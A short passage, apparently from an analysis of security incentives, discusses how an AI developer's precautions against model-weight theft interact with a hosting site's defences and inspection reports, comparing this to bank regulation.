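In the weakest-link version, the developer tries harder because its own precautions are no longer wasted. It relaxes only where one strong defence makes the other unnecessary, and even there the probability of theft falls below the original 0.70. A developer could also relax because it treats a host's good inspection result as proof that the host is safe, which the model leaves out. Financial regulators try to prevent this by leaving each bank's legal duty in place, but a bank that can't inspect its supplier may do little more than file the regulator's report. An AI developer with a large contract could do more with such a report, for example by refusing to load its best model at a site with serious findings until the host had fixed them.
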